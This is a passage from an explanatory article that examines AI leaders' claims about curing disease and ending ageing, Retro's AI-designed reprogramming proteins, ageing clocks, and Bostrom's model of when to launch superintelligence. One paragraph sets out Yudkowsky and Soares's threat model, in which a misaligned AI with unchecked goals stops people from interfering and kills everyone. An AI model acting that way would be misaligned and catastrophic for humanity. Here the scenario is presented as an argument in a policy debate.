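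Better evidence could come fairly soon. According to 凤凰网's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026), the trial will take up to 18 people, 12 with glaucoma and 6 with a sudden loss of blood supply to the optic nerve. It will matter whether the gains last after patients stop taking doxycycline, and whether patients can also read more letters on an eye chart. The trial's safety committee has recommended tripling the dose. If patients on the higher dose improve more, luck and practice will be much less likely explanations.

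Even if ER-100 works, it would treat only one cause of blindness. Glaucoma kills hardly anyone, so curing it would barely change life expectancy. Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, the company's chief scientist, told Ledford that "we're not looking at whole-body rejuvenation at this point in time." Rejuvenating the whole body would mean delivering genes to trillions of cells in dozens of tissues, each of which might need a different dose. Delivery also matters for NewLimit, whose drug consists of RNA instructions for transcription factors inside tiny fat particles, according to pharmaphorum's *NewLimit raises $435m for liver trials, and other financings*. Such particles tend to collect in the liver after an injection, which makes the liver by far the easiest organ to treat this way.

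### OpenAI's experiment with Retro

OpenAI's most direct link to ageing research is a project with Retro to design better Yamanaka factors, which OpenAI described in *Accelerating life sciences research* (August 2025). With the natural factors, fewer than 0.1 per cent of treated cells typically become stem cells, and the change can take three weeks or longer. The factors work even less well on cells from old or sick people, the very people a longevity company wants to treat.

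The company built GPT-4b micro by taking a small version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and training it further, mostly on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so it can be written as a string of letters, and a language model can learn which strings tend to make working proteins. For many of the proteins, the training data also included a description in words, the sequences of related proteins and the names of proteins that interact with it, so researchers could ask for a protein with particular properties. This approach suited the Yamanaka factors because much of each one has no fixed shape, which leaves models that rely on a protein's shape with little information to use.

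Retro's scientists asked the model to redesign two of the factors, SOX2 and KLF4. SOX2 has 317 amino acids and KLF4 has 513, and each of those 830 positions can hold any of 20 amino acids. That gives about 10^1080 combinations, of which a laboratory can test a few thousand. People usually stay close to the natural protein, changing a few positions at a time. The model changed more than 100 of SOX2's amino acids on average, about a third of the protein.

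The scientists then made the proposed proteins and tested them in human cells, mostly fibroblasts, a type found in skin. They looked for markers, molecules that appear as a cell turns into a stem cell, some early in the process and others only near the end.

| What Retro tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New versions of SOX2 | Natural SOX2 | Over 30 per cent did better (under 10 per cent is typical of older methods) |
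| New versions of KLF4 | The best mixtures from the SOX2 round | 14 did better, nearly half of those tested |
| The best of both together | The four natural factors | Late markers appeared several days sooner |
| The new factors, delivered as RNA to cells from three donors over 50 | Stem cells that contractors had made with natural factors | Over 30 per cent of cells showed markers within 7 days, and the results beat the contractors' |
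| Repair of DNA damage | The natural factors, and an inactive protein | Less damage remained |

As protein design, this is very good work. A protein with a third of its parts changed would not normally function, but a large share of these designs beat the original. The resulting stem cells had normal chromosomes and could develop into all the main types of tissue.

Under its headline, OpenAI reported a 50-fold increase in markers, but this doesn't mean that cells became 50 times younger. On day 10, two late markers were plentiful in cells with the new proteins and undetectable in cells with the natural ones. Dividing by a number close to zero produces a very large ratio. The figure may therefore mostly reflect that the new proteins act sooner, and the gap could be much smaller after three weeks, when the natural proteins have had time to work.

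The DNA experiment is more relevant to ageing, since broken DNA builds up in old cells. The scientists damaged fibroblasts with doxorubicin, a cancer drug that breaks both strands of DNA, and measured a chemical sign of the breaks. OpenAI reports results for two of the new mixtures. Both left less damage than an inactive protein did (p = 0.03 and p = 0.01), but OpenAI gives a p-value against the natural factors for only one of them (p = 0.04). A p-value of 0.04 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25. When researchers make several comparisons, one such result is weak evidence, and after a standard correction only the 0.01 result would count as significant. The results are a promising hint about repair, but the experiment used drug-damaged cells rather than aged ones.

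A more basic difficulty is that nearly all the results in the table measure how well the proteins turn adult cells into stem cells. That is full reprogramming, which a treatment inside the body has to avoid. The mixtures in the fibroblast tests also still contained MYC. If cells reach the stem cell state faster, doctors might have less time to stop the process before the cells lose their identity. The new factors are much more clearly useful for making stem cells in the lab that doctors could turn into healthy tissue and transplant. Retro also works on cell therapies, so the factors may do the most good there.

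Before this work could lengthen human lives, someone would have to show that the new factors can make a cell younger without erasing its identity, that this keeps old animals alive longer without causing tumours, and that the same holds in people. Boris Power, who leads OpenAI's research partnerships, says that "problems that once took years can shift in days" when expert researchers use such tools. In this case the model helped design the proteins but didn't shorten those later steps, and neither does GPT-Rosalind, the company's newer biology model.

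OpenAI discloses that Altman is an investor in Retro and says its research team formed the collaboration, which there is no particular reason to doubt. But when OpenAI presents the experiment as a breakthrough, it is also promoting a company its chief executive partly owns, even though his stake doesn't affect how the cells behave.

### Why it is so hard to prove that a treatment slows ageing

A mouse study of lifespan takes about three years. Following a group of 40-year-old people until most had died would take decades. Starting with older volunteers shortens the trial, and a treatment that halved the speed of ageing would show up in a trial of a few thousand people. But a first treatment would probably do much less. If it slowed ageing by 10 per cent in 70-year-olds, 29.9 per cent of the treated group would die within eight years, compared with 30.9 per cent of the placebo group. Researchers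 would need about 70,000 people to detect a gap that small reliably, and few start-ups could pay for such a trial or wait that long for the result.

Regulation is another obstacle. The FDA approves drugs for diseases and has never treated ageing as one. To get around this, American researchers designed a trial called TAME, in which 3,000 people in their late sixties and seventies would take the cheap diabetes drug metformin or a placebo for six years. The trial would measure how soon they developed any of several diseases of old age. A drug that delayed heart disease, cancer and dementia together would very likely be acting on something those diseases share. The researchers spent about a decade seeking funding, partly because no company can earn much from a drug whose patent has expired. Felipe Sierra, who used to run the biology of ageing division at America's National Institute on Aging,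 told Axios that promising treatments are "not being tested properly in humans".

Companies such as Life Biosciences and Retro target a single disease. This helps them get drugs to patients and stay in business, but it doesn't settle whether the drugs slow ageing. Axios pointed out that later trials of ER-100 will have to show that it treats glaucoma, not that it slows ageing.

### Are biological-age tests good enough?

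The other shortcut is to measure ageing itself. An ageing clock is a formula that estimates a person's age from a sample, usually of blood. Researchers take samples from thousands of people, measure chemical tags on their DNA or the levels of many proteins, and use a computer to find the combination that best predicts age. If the clock gives 58 for a woman of 50, her "biological age" is 58. Newer clocks predict the risk of death or the pace of decline instead of calendar age. If a clock really tracked ageing, a company could test a drug in a year or two with a few hundred people.

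Supporters can point out that people who score older than their actual age on these clocks tend to die sooner than others of the same age. Medicine relies on similar shortcuts elsewhere. Doctors accept that a drug that lowers blood pressure will prevent strokes, without requiring every new pill to be tested for its effect on strokes.

Doctors trust blood pressure, though, because many long trials showed that lowering it saves lives. No one has shown this for an ageing clock. Grey hair also predicts death quite well, but dyeing it doesn't make people live longer. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs corrected the heartbeats, but a large trial found that they increased deaths.

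Whether a treatment appears to slow ageing can also depend on which clock is used. In an American trial called CALERIE, about 200 healthy adults either ate as usual or tried to cut their calories by a quarter for two years. One clock, which estimates the pace of ageing, showed a slowdown of 2 to 3 per cent in the group that ate less, but two other well-known clocks showed no significant effect.

Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, reported that six protein-based ageing clocks gave younger readings in a trial of rentosertib, Insilico's drug for scarred lungs. Agreement among six clocks is stronger evidence than a reading from one, but the volunteers were seriously ill, and an illness that scars the lungs changes many of the body's proteins. If the drug made their lungs healthier, that alone might explain the younger readings. Garth identifies this as the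 main problem, and a trial in healthy old people would be the natural way to settle it.

Reprogramming makes the clocks even harder to trust. Many of them measure chemical tags on DNA, which reprogramming resets. A fully reprogrammed cell has an age of about zero on such a clock, even though it has lost its function and could start a tumour. A young reading could therefore come from either a rejuvenated cell or a dangerous one.

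On present evidence, the clocks can help a company decide which of ten drugs to study further, but they cannot show that any of those drugs lengthens life. That could change if researchers stored samples from the big trials and later checked whether the people whose clocks slowed most also lived longest.

### Treatments already on sale

Clinics and websites already sell biological-age tests, supplements, and infusions of blood plasma from young donors. According to Axios, the FDA has twice warned the public that there is no evidence these infusions help. Sierra called the people behind such promises "snake oil people" and distinguished them from scientists doing serious work.

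A scientist can be on both sides of this distinction. Sinclair's earlier company, Sirtris, worked on resveratrol, a substance in red wine, and on related drugs. The British drug company GSK bought Sirtris for $720 million in 2008 and closed it five years later without having produced a medicine. Resveratrol is still sold as a supplement because American law lets companies sell supplements without first proving that they work. ER-100 will have to be shown to work before it can be sold as a medicine.

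Personal regimens, such as the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson's, have a different weakness. A person who changes diet, sleep and dozens of pills at once can't tell which of them had an effect, or what would have happened without them. The biological-age tests many customers use to check their progress have all the faults of the clocks in the trials, with no placebo group to reveal them. If NewLimit's drug fails, its investors will lose their money and everyone will know why, but a customer who pays for young plasma will probably never find out whether it worked.

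## What other technology leaders have predicted about disease and death

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a rival of Brockman's company and the maker of the AI model Claude. On 10 November 2026, six days after Brockman spoke, Amodei said in a video for potential investors in Anthropic that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*).

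People in technology often fail to distinguish three claims of very different size: that AI will cure most diseases, that people will live much longer, and that death will become a choice. Curing cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy, and people who never aged would still die in accidents.

| Speaker and date | Curing most diseases | A much longer life | Death as a choice | Speaker's stake |
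|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, November 2026 | "Significant strides" within 12 to 18 months | Not mentioned | Possible, no date | President of OpenAI |
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | Most, within 5 to 10 years of "powerful AI" | Lifespan doubles to 150 in the same period | Perhaps, after that | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei, November 2026 | Four kinds of disease gone in under a decade | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Selling shares in Anthropic |
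| Demis Hassabis, April 2025 | All, perhaps within about a decade | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Runs Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs |
| Sam Altman, February 2025 | All, no date | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Runs OpenAI, invests in Retro |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | All, eventually | Escape velocity by 2030 | People will live as long as they want | Sells books, has sold supplements |
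| Peter Diamandis, 2025 | Not mentioned | Escape velocity after 2030 | Not mentioned | Co-founded a chain of longevity clinics |
| Elon Musk, 2026 | Not mentioned | "Semi-immortality" is solvable, no date | Not mentioned | Owns an AI company |
| Bryan Johnson, October 2026 | His own disease, perhaps within 30 years | Slower or reversed ageing, perhaps within 30 years | Plans to live forever | Sells supplements and health care |

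Brockman's deadline is about two years earlier than any other in the table, but he also promised the least. Anyone who expects cancer to be gone by 2036 should expect some progress against it by 2028, so Amodei could agree with Brockman's forecast without changing his own.

Amodei gave a lifespan, a timeframe and a rough way to reach it, while Brockman gave none of these details about death. Brockman was also more certain, saying that all of it was possible, whereas Amodei warned that there was "certainly no guarantee this is biologically possible".

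### Amodei's ten years

Amodei made the most detailed argument for any of these forecasts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years.

Amodei reasoned that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people often make them, and often long after they first became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei concluded that biology is short of talent, which AI could supply, and guessed that with AI such discoveries would come at least ten times as often. He doubted that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, because cells and animals take time to respond however clever the experimenter is.

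CRISPR is also evidence against Amodei's prediction, because the first approved therapy came 11 years after scientists learned to program it. At that pace, an equally important discovery in 2027 would lead to its first approved therapy in about 2038, after his ten years were over.

Amodei had a good answer to this. He argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Suppose that 3 per cent of people in their late seventies develop Alzheimer's each year, and a trial gives 1,000 of them a placebo and 1,000 a drug. After a year, about 30 people on the placebo have the disease. If the drug prevents one case in five, about 24 people taking it have the disease, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If it prevents nine in ten, only 3 do, and the trial is large enough to show that the drug works. But Alzheimer's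 starts in the brain many years before symptoms appear. A drug that only worked at that early stage would need a much longer trial, however effective it was.

Some of his estimates are too high even on his own assumptions. He noted that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year, and thought AI might cut them by 95 per cent or more. At 2 per cent a year, rates would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and 87 per cent in a century. A 95 per cent fall would take 148 years of progress at that rate, which is more than he expected AI to deliver.

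His case for doubling the lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he called another doubling, to 150, "on trend". He acknowledged that the methods would have to be different, because the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths. But that difference is a reason not to extend the trend at all. In the Gompertz example with a 0.1 per cent risk of death at age 30, half the group would reach 150 only if the risk doubled every 29 years instead of every 8. They would have to age at little more than a quarter of the present speed, which no drug has come close to achieving in any mammal.

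Amodei has kept to roughly the same dates since the essay. He counted from the arrival of "powerful AI", meaning systems that could do nearly everything a biologist does, including running experiments. He thought this could come as early as 2026, and he imagined his whole list complete between late 2031 and late 2036. At Davos in January 2025 he said that lifespans could double in as little as five to ten years, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he again gave a range of five to ten years, this time for curing most diseases. Counted from that month, the range almost exactly matches the dates in the essay.

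Amodei's certainty has changed much more. In the essay, he expected some rare cancers to persist, thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and promised only better treatment for heart disease. He also warned that everything in it "could very easily be wrong". 新浪网's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026) reported that on 23 September 2026, when he shared the news of Claude's gene-editing finding, he said curing most diseases within 10 years was achievable if researchers could use AI at every stage of biomedical research. In November, when Anthropic had shares to sell, he said that all four kinds of disease were going to disappear, though he kept an "I think" and an "if we do this right". Anthropic's letter to investors was more careful, referring to "potentially curing" diseases.

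### Hassabis and Altman

In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set a goal of helping science cure, prevent or manage all diseases by the end of the century. Hassabis suggested a much shorter timescale in April 2025. Asked about the end of disease on the American television programme *60 Minutes*, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so". He reasoned that AI could cut the time it takes to design a drug from years to months or even weeks. The drugs would still have to go through human trials.

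Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, has been more cautious. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), he said AI might help people beat cancer within his generation's lifetime. His prediction allows several decades and covers only one group of diseases.

Altman committed himself to even less. In *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay, he wrote that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases", but people could imagine such a world long before computers existed. He gave no date and did not mention death, so Brockman went further in public than his chief executive had in that essay.

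Altman has also shown an interest in avoiding death through uploading, which would copy the pattern of a brain into software. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes him as saying in 2016 of uploading human brains to the cloud, "I'd love that." Two years later he signed up with Nectome, a start-up that hopes to preserve brains so that they can be digitised later. If uploading worked, and if the copy were the same person, death could become a choice without any progress against ageing, but both conditions are very uncertain. Amodei considers uploading almost certainly possible in principle, but he left it out of his forecast because he didn't expect it within ten years.

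Truthdig then argues that Altman wants humanity to go extinct, since digital people would no longer be human. That claim goes well beyond the quotation. Altman called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of merging with machines, and wanting it for oneself doesn't mean wanting it for everyone.

### Kurzweil, Diamandis and Musk

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, has predicted for decades that humans and machines will merge. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reports that he expects medicines developed with AI to bring longevity escape velocity by 2030. He also thinks the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

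Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, predicts a similar date. In 2025, TechSpot reported, he advised people not to die "from something stupid" before 2030, because he expected a combination of technologies to bring escape velocity after that.

For either forecast to come true, older Americans' remaining life expectancy would soon have to start rising about 16 times as fast as it has since 1900. A treatment that could do this by 2030 would need to be in large trials already, but the most advanced test of rejuvenation in people is a phase 1 trial in the eye.

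Musk avoided this difficulty by giving no date. He said in 2026 that longevity, or "semi-immortality", was an extremely solvable problem. According to TechSpot, he argued that nobody has an old left arm and a young right arm, so some program must make the whole body age together, and scientists could change it.

Musk is right that a person's two arms age together, but this doesn't require a program. The two front tyres on a car also wear out together, because they are made of the same rubber and have travelled the same distance. Some parts of the body also age faster than others. A woman's ovaries usually stop working at around 50, when her heart and lungs may have decades left. A shared signal in the blood could still drive part of ageing, and researchers are looking for one, but Musk's example doesn't show that it exists.

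In 2022 Musk told an interviewer that people shouldn't try to live for a really long time, because most people never change their minds and society would stagnate. His newer remark is about whether longer life is possible, so he could hold both opinions.

### Bryan Johnson

Johnson made his fortune from the payments company Braintree and now spends more than $2 million a year on his health. He takes 30 pills a day and has collected 4.2 billion data points about his body in five years, as Mills (2026) reported in *This "Don't Die" guy has his limits for AI*. He plans to live forever. If his body fails, he is open to continuing as an AI agent trained on his personality, though he would strongly prefer to stay as he is.

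He is less impressed with current AI than the people who build it are. "I would never trust my health to an AI," he said in the October interview, because the models still make stupid mistakes. He does use AI to make sense of his data, which he thinks no human could master. He hopes that if he lives another 30 years, AI will be able to cure his disease and slow or reverse his ageing. That would be in about 2056, much later than most of the others predict.

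The disease is autoimmune gastritis, in which the immune system attacks the stomach. Doctors diagnosed it in May 2026 and Johnson announced it on 30 June, according to AsiaOne's *Biohacker who wants to live forever reveals he has autoimmune disease* (2026). The first sign was a persistent lack of iron. *Bryan Johnson Spent Tens of Millions Trying Not to Die* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an endoscopy and several biopsies then confirmed an early stage of the disease. It has no cure and can lead to cancer. Johnson wrote that he would "try and solve it".

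Some people wondered whether Johnson's regimen had failed or even caused the illness. A single case can't settle that, nor can one person's good test results show that the regimen works. Johnson has had an underactive thyroid since he was 21, which often has an autoimmune cause as well, so the problem may be much older than the regimen. The diagnosis gives more reason to doubt his faith in measurement, because he may have had the disease for years before his medical team noticed it.

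Johnson's companies profit from that faith. Blueprint sells supplements, protein powder and olive oil, and Immortals offers personal medical care for $75,000 to $1 million a year, according to Mills in *Inside Bryan Johnson's quest to make 300 the new 70* (2026). Johnson calls his online presence "performance art" and is frank about the business. When he said that basically every longevity treatment on social media was snake oil, Mills pointed out that this included him, and Johnson agreed, adding that "most things don't work."

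Johnson had a worse answer to the suggestion that he pay for clinical trials. He said in the same interview that their results would be "insignificant in the grand scheme of things" (quoted in *Bryan Johnson's Rx for immortality*, Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). He would rather change how people think about death. But the researchers behind TAME, the planned metformin trial, had great trouble finding money. His eight million followers could learn from a trial like theirs whether at least one of the pills on offer is worth taking.

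### "Death is optional" before 2026

Others had called death optional before Brockman. In March 2015 the website Edge published a conversation between the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman under the title *Death Is Optional*. Harari said that scientists had come to see death as a set of technical problems, such as a clogged artery or a spreading tumour, and to assume that each must have a technical solution. Some very rich people, he said, had started to think that they might not have to die. Kahneman summed this up as "Death is optional", and Harari repeated the phrase.

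Kahneman was putting Harari's point more briefly, and nothing suggests he was making his own forecast. Harari used the phrase to introduce a warning. He said that death had always been the great equaliser, and that poor people would be very angry if, in 50 or 100 years, they still died while the rich paid to avoid death. In the quoted remark, Brockman doesn't say who would get the choice.

José Luis Cordeiro and David Wood, two advocates of life extension, predicted in 2018 that death would be optional by 2045. They were in Spain promoting their book *La muerte de la muerte* (The Death of Death), and explained that people would still die in accidents, but no longer of old age or illness. The date may well prove wrong, but they made clear which deaths they meant, whereas Brockman did not.

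### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Kurzweil said in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40. The science writer Adam Becker recalls this in *More Everything Forever* (2025), in a chapter that shares its title, *Machines of Loving Grace*, with Amodei's essay. Kurzweil turned 76 in 2024. By the Gompertz law, a 76-year-old man with the body of a 40-year-old would have about one twenty-third of the usual risk of dying at his age. No treatment available in 2024 had such an effect. Becker hoped to ask Kurzweil about the forecast, but Kurzweil declined an interview.

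In January 2025 Hassabis expressed a more modest hope, that Isomorphic Labs would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year, but in November 2026 the company was still preparing for its first trial.

Hassabis's prediction about starting a trial is also the closest match for TechSpot's assertion that people have promised huge breakthroughs "in the next 12 to 18 months" since ChatGPT's launch. The timeframe is similar, but a trial starts several years before a breakthrough. Amodei's forecasts since 2022 have allowed five to ten years, and Hassabis allowed about a decade for the end of disease. Altman gave no date. These leaders' predictions don't support TechSpot's assertion, though someone less prominent may have made such a promise.

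A fairer complaint would be that most of the industry's medical forecasts have had deadlines too distant or too vague for the forecasts to have failed yet. Brockman's is unusual because his audience can check it by May 2028, as far as its wording allows.

### The critics and the replies

In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said that many AI researchers were so sure a cure for cancer was coming that they had taken up smoking. He called this a "mass psychosis". TechSpot's account includes no names or numbers, so the story is anecdotal and may have begun as a joke. The reasoning would be bad even if the cure arrived on time, because cancer accounts for only about a third of smoking deaths in the United States. Most of the others are from heart and lung disease.

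*Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects many of the medical objections to Amodei's November forecast. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, called it "not likely", because biologists still understand so little of the body and randomised trials in people take so long. He expected steady, incremental progress. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who describes himself as very optimistic about AI in health, called the forecast impossible. So did Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, according to Constantin. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer medicine company, thought a realistic goal was to make advanced cancer a disease that people live with for years, like HIV.

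Ricks and Topol are hard to dismiss as opponents of AI. Lilly uses AI, and its venture arm has invested in NewLimit, so Ricks would gain if the optimists were right.

Amodei had already answered part of this in his essay. He replied to the complaint that biology lacks data by arguing that AI would not only analyse existing data but also design and run the experiments that produce more. He replied to the complaint about trials by arguing that very effective drugs get through them faster. That second reply works for a drug that cures most patients within months, but not for four whole categories of disease at once, some of which scientists barely understand. The founders claim a much smaller saving in their letter, where they write that Anthropic's work can cut the time needed to write a trial report "from months to minutes".

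Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, whom a jury convicted of defrauding investors in her blood-testing company, Theranos. The comparison is unfair because Holmes misled people about what her machines could already do, while Amodei gave what any investor could recognise as an opinion about the future. The biotech executive Rami Elghandour said the pitch reeked "of desperation", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). But Amodei had published most of the forecast two years earlier, so the share sale is a better explanation for his bolder wording than for his belief.

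*More Everything Forever* criticizes technology billionaires more broadly. Becker argues that they believe in a kind of salvation through technology, which promises an escape from death and gives them a noble reason to keep expanding their businesses. This may be true of some of them, but a forecast can be right even if the forecaster badly wants it to be.

His argument is stronger when he questions the assumption that exponential progress continues. Kurzweil's dates depend on that assumption, which he bases on computing, where chips improved at a steady rate for decades. In drug development, by contrast, Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, even though chemists' tools, including their computers, had improved enormously. The decline levelled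 off after 2010, but a new drug still costs far more to develop than it did in the 1950s.

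## The promise of longer life in the argument over the pace of AI

About 170,000 people die every day. If AI will soon be able to prevent most of those deaths, each month of delay means millions more deaths. But if AI might kill everyone, a few more years of safety research could be worth far more than the cures they would delay. How fast people want companies to build AI therefore depends partly on how much of a forecast like Brockman's they believe.

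Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued against slowing AI development in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, as Fortune (2023) reported. He called deaths that AI could have prevented had it not been slowed "a form of murder", a phrase 404 Media used in its headline, *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder*. In January 2026, his firm reposted a podcast episode about the manifesto, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

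"Murder" is the wrong word, because a politician who delays a cure doesn't kill the patient. But the patient still dies, so the argument needs an answer even without the accusation of murder. Its main weakness is that Andreessen counts the deaths from developing AI slowly but leaves out any that developing it fast could cause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well rather than by writing its goals, and they can't yet check what goals it ends up with. If the system became far more capable than people and had different goals, it would have both a reason and the means to stop them from interfering. Everyone would die, so no one could learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI.

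### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. That is about 0.76 per cent of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people.

Suppose that AI would end all deaths the moment it arrived, and that only people now alive count. Waiting a year would then mean 62 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The extra year of safety work would save more lives than that, on average, only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. Lowering the risk by one point would save 82 million lives, and lowering it by half a point would save 41 million.

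This figure is too high if the risk of extinction is large, because some of the people who die during the wait would otherwise have died in the disaster. The break-even point falls to 0.61 points with a 20 per cent risk and to 0.38 points with a 50 per cent risk.

Much of the disagreement about pace is over how large the risk is now. Someone who estimates it at 1 per cent shouldn't wait more than about 16 months, even if waiting would remove all of it. If they instead think the risk is 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of it each year, they should wait, because the first year would lower it by two percentage points. Nobody has a good estimate of the current risk or of how fast research reduces it.

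The sum also assumes the case most favourable to speed, in which AI ends all deaths. That would require much more than curing diseases, and the break-even point changes greatly under other assumptions.

| What AI achieves | Who counts | Break-even cut in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ends all deaths | People now alive | 0.76 |
| Ends half of all deaths | People now alive | 0.38 |
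| Ends cancer deaths | People now alive | 0.12 |
| Ends cancer deaths, measured in years of life | People now alive | 0.04 |
| Ends all deaths | Also everyone born in the next 100 years | 0.29 |
| Ends all deaths | Also everyone born in the next 1,000 years | 0.04 |

The cancer rows assume 10 million deaths a year. Years of life are the fairer measure for those rows, because a person saved from cancer gains about 14 years, based on the American figures, while the average person would lose about 40 to extinction. The last two rows assume 130 million births a year.

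A year's delay would lead to as many extra deaths if cures came gradually as if they came all at once. Suppose deaths fall steadily to zero over the 20 years after AI arrives. Pushing that schedule back a year adds 3.1 million deaths in each of those 20 years, or 62 million in total. The total would be lower only if some of the progress happened anyway, which is likely, since a pause on building stronger models wouldn't stop laboratories from using the ones they have.

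Even people who count future generations have a reason not to delay AI forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk from AI. Waiting makes sense in the model as long as another year of safety work improves humanity's chances by more than the other dangers reduce them. If those dangers carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, a year of safety work would have to improve humanity's chances by more than about 0.1 percentage points to justify the wait. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent, and worried that people who cared only about their own survival would rationally accept even more risk.

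### Bostrom's timing paper

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make AI risk a serious subject with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI far more capable than people. In it, he treated reducing extinction risk as a moral priority, largely for the sake of future generations. In February 2026 he reached a very different conclusion when he asked what would be best for people already alive.

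He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

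(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. Bostrom also shows that if AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If it added three, roughly what a cure for cancer would bring, the limit would be 7 per cent.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom's next model looks for the best time to launch. The risk of catastrophe starts at p and falls at a rate r as safety work advances. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The wait that gives people the most years of life on average is

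t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the logarithm is negative, the model recommends launching at once.

| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 1 per cent a year | Risk falls 10 per cent a year | Risk falls 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20 per cent | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50 per cent | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
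| 80 per cent | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 95 per cent | Wait 31.4 years | Wait 15.5 years | Wait 4.8 years |

These percentages are relative, so a risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent becomes 18 per cent. Bostrom's paper has 14.3 years in the bottom left cell, but a reader who reran the model found that the figure should be about 31.4, and the formula gives the same result.

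In the model, the best wait is short when safety work is very fast, because the danger soon passes, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The best time to launch can come while the danger is still high. In the case with an eight-month wait, the launch has a nearly 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

That short wait depends heavily on an unrealistic death rate. To give people 40 years on average, Bostrom assumes that a constant 2.5 per cent die each year. In a world of 8.2 billion, that would mean 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the 62 million implied by his daily figure. Most deaths will come later than he assumes, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged. With a death rate of 0.76 per cent, the same formula gives a wait of 11 years instead of eight months, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent. Eleven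 years is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much more realistic than eight months.

In Bostrom's model, the optimal wait before launch rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people care 3 per cent less about each further year into the future. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the optimal wait falls to zero. If people also value extra years less when they already have many, it is 1.1 years.

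In a later version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. A pause at that point achieves more than an earlier pause of the same length, and the best length is often a few months or years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also lists ways a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work into secret military programmes or by turning into a permanent ban. He writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

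Some readers still took the paper's conditional argument as advice. Jack Clark, who has influence over the pace of AI as a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under a heading that ended "so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026).

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström similarly described Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, and called the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

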